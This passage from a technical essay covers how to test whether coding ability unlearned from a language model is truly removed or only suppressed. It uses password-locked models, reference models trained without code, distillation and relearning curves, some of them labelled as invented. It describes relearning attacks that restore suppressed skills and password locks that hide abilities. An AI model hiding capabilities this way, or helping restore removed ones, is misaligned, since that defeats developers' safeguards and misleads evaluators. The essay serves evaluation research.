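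For a test on MBPP, the evaluator can password-lock the original model that the unlearning started from. The locked model should score about as well as the original with the password and close to zero without it. The evaluator then runs the same relearning test on it as on the unlearned model, with no password in any prompt. If the locked model's score climbs within the first 10 or 30 examples, the budget and learning rates are strong enough to expose a skill hidden in this way. If it stays near zero, the test is too weak, and an equally flat curve from the unlearned model is not evidence that the ability is gone.

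A simple password lock may be easier to break than an unlearning edit, so testing on one locked model is a fairly lenient check. An evaluator could make the check harder by simulating the relearning attack while training the lock, as Tang and Khanna did to harden counterfactual distillation. On QwQ-32B, the hardened version withstood ten training examples but failed at 25, so an evaluator who stopped at ten would have wrongly concluded that the model had lost the behaviour.

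## Compare with a model that never learned to code

The password-locked model shows whether a relearning test can detect an existing skill. The evaluator also needs to know how the same test affects a model that never learned to code, because training on Python exercises can create a skill as well as restore one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) makes the same distinction and notes that training on good enough demonstrations can do either.

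Models trained only on old text show how well a model can code without having learned to. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. Models of this kind were given a few Python functions in the prompt and 100 attempts at each HumanEval problem. They solved some of the problems, and larger models did slightly better. Every correct answer was a one-line program or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the prompt included a function that encodes text by shifting each letter five places, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

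With enough training, a model that never learned to code can nearly match one that has seen code. In *talkie-1930-coder*, the Hugging Face user ricdomolm trained the 1930 model on 100,000 records of software agents at work, then tested it on 446 tasks from SWE-bench, which asks a model to fix faults in real software projects. It solved an average of 20 tasks, or 4.5 percent. A companion model first trained on modern web text received the same agent training and solved about 26, or 5.75 percent. The gap is slightly less than two standard errors, based on the variation between runs. Both scores are low, but someone who saw only the web model's score might have attributed it to code the model had read before the agent training.

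After 100,000 examples, then, earlier exposure to code made little difference. Whether the ability is gone or only suppressed is better judged by how much training each model needs to reach a given score before that point. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) supports using learning speed this way, since it found that a model learned the identifiers of medical terms sooner when it already partly associated each term with its identifier.

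### The ideal reference

The best reference model would have the same architecture and training as the original, but with all code removed from the training data. If the unlearned model relearned Python faster than the reference, the difference would come from whatever unlearning had left behind.

Only Meta could build a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that never learned to code, because outsiders don't have the training data. Building it would cost about as much as building the original.

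Even Meta would have to decide what "without code" means, because so much code appears outside software repositories. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a collection of 428 billion tokens taken entirely from ordinary web pages that contain code. Mathematics pages contain code too. In *Nemotron-CC-Math*, Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues (2025) gathered 101 million mathematical documents and found code snippets in about 4.3 million of them. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 43.5 percent on MBPP+ when this collection made up 30 percent of its further training, compared with 29.2 percent with FineMath, an older mathematics collection. Mahabadi and colleagues attribute the improvement to the snippets, which older extraction tools often lost or garbled.

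Some published "no code" models would make poor references. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, trained models with and without code on a 10-trillion-token collection, but they removed only standalone programs. They kept notebooks, question-and-answer pages and other text containing code. That suited their study of whether pure code improves reasoning, but their "no code" model was still trained on plenty of Python.

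Mistakes in the filter can bias the comparison in either direction. If the filter misses some code, the reference model will have already learned some Python and will relearn quickly, so an unlearned model that kept part of its skill may look no faster. If the filter removes mathematics and technical manuals along with code, the reference model learns poorly, and the unlearned model appears to have kept more of its skill than it did.

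Removing code may also change abilities that seem unrelated to programming, and researchers disagree about whether it helps or hurts them. In *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023), a 2.6-billion-parameter model trained partly on code beat a 13-billion-parameter model trained without code on most reasoning tasks. But when Zhao, Fang and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed, pure code lowered performance on mathematics benchmarks by 14 percent overall. An evaluator should therefore report scores on GSM8K and general knowledge for the reference model as well as for the other two.

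### Four substitutes

| Substitute | What it holds constant | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Small models trained with and without code | Architecture, training method and the rest of the data | Whether the result carries over to a full-sized model |
| A larger model trained on filtered data | Size and most of the training data | How much code the filter missed |
| The unlearned model distilled into fresh weights | Size, architecture and behaviour before relearning | Damage or leftover skill that the copy inherits |
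| A model trained on text from before computers | The near-total absence of code | Differences in almost everything else it read |

**Small pairs.** Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, ran the most informative experiment with small models. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion tokens of Korean, then trained a reference with the same architecture on the English alone. They built another pair for arithmetic, in which the reference saw addition and subtraction but had extra English text in place of multiplication and division. (In their paper the model without the skill is the "oracle", and "reference model" means the one that has it.)

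They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the reference's outputs, on Korean text as well as English, until the two behaved almost identically. No unlearning method that works on outputs could do better. They then trained both models on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates and compared each model's best result at each point in training. The imitator learned Korean much faster than the reference did.

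A third model started from random weights and learned to imitate the same reference. It then learned Korean about as fast as the reference did. Before the relearning test, the two imitators behaved alike but had different weights, so the bilingual one's advantage in relearning Korean must have come from something that did not show in its outputs.

The Korean comparison is flawed because the English-only reference had half as much total training and might have learned more slowly for that reason. But the arithmetic models all trained for the same number of steps, and the result was the same.

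An evaluator could test an unlearning method on a similar pair of small models for Python by applying Reveal and Release to the one that learned to code and comparing the result with the one that never did. This comparison would provide less evidence about the published Llama model. The models would also have to be large enough to program. *LightMTP*'s baseline, more than ten times as large as Lee and colleagues' models, could rarely solve an MBPP problem, so the evaluator would need easier exercises.

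**Filtered data.** Filtering is feasible for models close in size to those Xie and colleagues used. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their stricter filter used a keyword list to remove 8.4 percent of the documents from the main training stage. They replaced the lost tokens so that every model had the same amount of training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing subject, more than ten times what existing post-training safeguards withstood. These models can't serve as references for Python, because the filter targeted biology.

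Filtering individual tokens from training data can remove a capability more thoroughly than filtering whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For some models they removed whole documents, and for others only the medical words and phrases within documents. At the largest size, a model trained on unfiltered data needed only a thirtieth of the computing to predict medical text as well as the document-filtered model, and a 7,000th to match the token-filtered one. Models can learn a lot from fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, acquired some French from stray phrases in English documents. Code snippets on web pages could similarly teach a model some Python.

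They also unlearned medicine from ordinary models with RMU and counted the training tokens needed to bring each model's medical predictions back to the original level. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the answer depends on the reference:

| Reference | How many times more training it needed than the RMU model |
|---|---|
| Whole documents removed | 1.5 |
| Medical tokens visible, but not used as training targets | 3 |
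| Medical tokens replaced with a placeholder | 13 |

The RMU model appears to have lost most of its medical knowledge when compared with the document-filtered reference, but it has clearly kept a lot when compared with the strictest one. The strictest reference is the better guide because the other two had more opportunity to learn medicine. Code often appears inside other text, so an evaluator who relies on document filtering could easily mistake suppression for removal.

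**Distillation.** Lee and colleagues' work suggests a reference model that needs no filter. The evaluator trains a new model, starting from random weights, to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs. The new model should learn the abilities that the unlearned model still shows, and little of any ability that is only suppressed. If the unlearned model then relearns Python much faster than the new model does, its weights still held something useful for Python that its outputs didn't show.

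Lee and colleagues tested this with three unlearning methods. In every case, the distilled copy relearned more slowly than the unlearned model, and in some cases its curve came close to that of the model trained on filtered data. The weakest result was RMU on arithmetic. A copy inherits the faults of the model it is made from, and the RMU model still got 6.8 percent of multiplication and division problems right, while its score on addition and subtraction had fallen to 62 percent. With MaxEnt, which makes a model's predictions on forget data as uncertain as possible, the scores were 1.3 percent on multiplication and division and 80 percent on addition and subtraction. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report on a different unlearning method, gives the same warning about damage and adds that distillation will sometimes be too expensive.

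To save computing, Lee and colleagues also tried starting the copy from partly scrambled weights:

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise

At α = 0 the copy is unchanged, and when α and β are both 1 it starts from scratch. Raising α slowed relearning and increased the compute needed for distillation. At the strongest setting, the copy resisted relearning as well as a model trained on filtered data, using 60 to 80 percent as much compute. A lightly scrambled copy takes less compute but may keep some of the suppressed ability, so it is a less trustworthy reference.

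The amount of training required becomes a problem on a real model. Applying the procedure to Gemma-2-2B, with distillation on text equal to 0.015 percent of its original training data, lowered its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by nearly 5 percent on average. A copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct made with a similar amount of training might relearn Python slowly simply because it was damaged.

The training data of models built from old text contains almost no code, but the filtering is imperfect, and the pre-1931 model has learned some details of the Second World War. That model is publicly available, and talkie-lm's *talkie-web-13b-base* has the same architecture and was trained on the same number of tokens from the modern web. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) adds an old-text model with 7.2 billion parameters, close in size to the Llama and Mistral models in the unlearning experiments.

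Old-text models lack more than coding ability. Their training data leaves out modern mathematics and technical prose, and much of it comes from scanned pages. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, or 70 percent after simple cleaning. A reference trained on modern mathematics and technical prose would probably need less training to learn Python, so old-text models give a rough upper limit on how much a capable model needs. The evaluator should also use the base model, because the chat version was trained partly on conversations with Claude, a modern model that can program.

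### Three curves for MBPP

Suppose the evaluator has a good reference and puts it through the same relearning test as the original and the unlearned model. The training sets have to be much larger than MBPP's 374 training problems, because the reference may need thousands of examples. All the numbers below are invented. They show pass@1 on held-out MBPP problems for an original model, a reference and three possible results for the unlearned model:

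| Training examples | Original | Reference | Unlearned, result X | Unlearned, result Y | Unlearned, result Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 60% | 0% | 21% | 0% | 1% |
| 30 | 61% | 0% | 34% | 0% | 3% |
| 100 | 61% | 2% | 47% | 2% | 8% |
| 300 | 62% | 5% | 54% | 4% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 62% | 12% | 57% | 11% | 24% |
| 3,000 | 63% | 24% | 59% | 22% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 36% | 60% | 35% | 42% |

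A simple measure is the number of examples a model needs to reach half the original score, which here means 30 percent. The reference passes that level between 3,000 and 10,000 examples. Since 30 is halfway between 24 and 36, and each set is roughly three times the size of the one before, the estimate is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale:

√(3,000 × 10,000) ≈ 5,500 examples

The same calculation for the unlearned model gives about 21 examples for result X, 6,300 for Y and 1,700 for Z.

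Result X indicates that the coding ability was only suppressed. The unlearned model needed about 260 times fewer examples than the reference model, and no plausible flaw in the reference model could explain a gap that large. The original model's score rose by only 3 points, so practice with the test format explains little of the recovery.

Result Y indicates that the ability was removed. The unlearned model needed slightly more examples than the reference, but the difference is well within sampling error. With 208 held-out problems, a score of 30 percent has a standard error of about 3 points, so the reference's figure could be anywhere from about 4,000 to 7,600 examples.

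Even so, a model can relearn slowly while knowing more than it appears to. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the training data and, every 50 steps, also trained the model to predict some of those documents worse. They measured how much medical text each model then needed to match an ordinary model's predictions. At about a billion parameters, the figures were:

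| Model | Medical tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtered documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtered documents, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Filtered tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtered documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

The last model needed 20 times as much text as the one that had only missed the documents. It can hardly have known 20 times less, so the suppression must have made medicine harder to learn. An unlearning method could have a similar effect, and the resistance could cancel out the advantage of whatever skill remained. This makes the separate run on an unrelated task essential for result Y, although the resistance might apply only to code. (RMU's figure in this table is no evidence that RMU removes knowledge, because Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a model that had already missed the documents.)

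Result Z doesn't settle whether the coding ability is gone or only suppressed. The unlearned model needed about a third as many examples as the reference model, a larger difference than noise would usually produce. It may have kept part of its coding skill, or it may have had better English and mathematics than the reference. A reference trained on more strictly filtered data might also have needed 20,000 examples instead of 5,500.

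Training without any code, like the mathematics module in Reveal and Release, could help to settle whether the coding ability is gone or only suppressed. If the evaluator gives the same mathematics training to the unlearned model and the model that never learned to code, and only the unlearned one starts to solve Python problems, it must have kept some of the skill.

### Can a model rebuild the skill from what it kept?

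A defender of unlearning could object that no method can pass the relearning test. Programming draws on logic, arithmetic and careful reading of English, which an unlearning method is supposed to leave intact. A model that had lost Python might use these skills to relearn it from a few hundred examples, and the evaluator would wrongly report that the ability had only been suppressed.

Two papers give some support for this. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) left out one training dataset at a time and measured how well the model predicted code. Leaving out FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, hurt its predictions more than leaving out StarCoder, a collection of code. Some of those web pages contain code, but general text probably helps too. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on files and documentation for MoonBit, a young programming language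 with very little public code. The model then scored 42 percent on MBPP in MoonBit. It could already program in other languages, so it presumably had to learn little more than new notation.

The old-text models are evidence on the other side. The 1930 model did about as well as its modern counterpart on tests of basic language understanding and numeracy, but even with a few example programs in the prompt, it got no further than one-line functions. Reading and arithmetic at that level are evidently not enough for a model to learn to program quickly.

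Comparing with a reference model addresses much of the objection because the reference has the same general abilities to build on. If English and mathematics make Python easy to learn, the reference will learn it quickly too. Suppose the reference needed only 50 examples to reach half the original score. An unlearned model that also needed 50 would count as a case of removal, even though its score came back almost at once. That removal would be of little use to a developer who wanted to keep people from restoring the skill, so a report should give the number of examples as well as the comparison.

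This comparison gives an incomplete answer because a model may acquire general abilities by learning to code. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) cites evidence that training on code makes models better at entity tracking, which means following how things change through a text. An unlearned model could lose Python completely but keep this ability, and so relearn Python faster than a reference model that never had it. Whether that ability counts as a remnant of the coding skill depends partly on how the skill is defined. The evaluator can reduce the problem by training the reference model on code-free tracking exercises until it tracks entities as well as the unlearned model.

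The reference model should also match what the method claims to remove. If the method is meant to remove only Python, the reference should have been trained on Java, JavaScript and other languages, and it will probably learn Python about as easily as the 8-billion-parameter model learned MoonBit. A method meant to remove all programming needs a reference trained on no programming languages. Xie and colleagues describe their result as the removal of coding ability, so their Llama model needs this stricter comparison.
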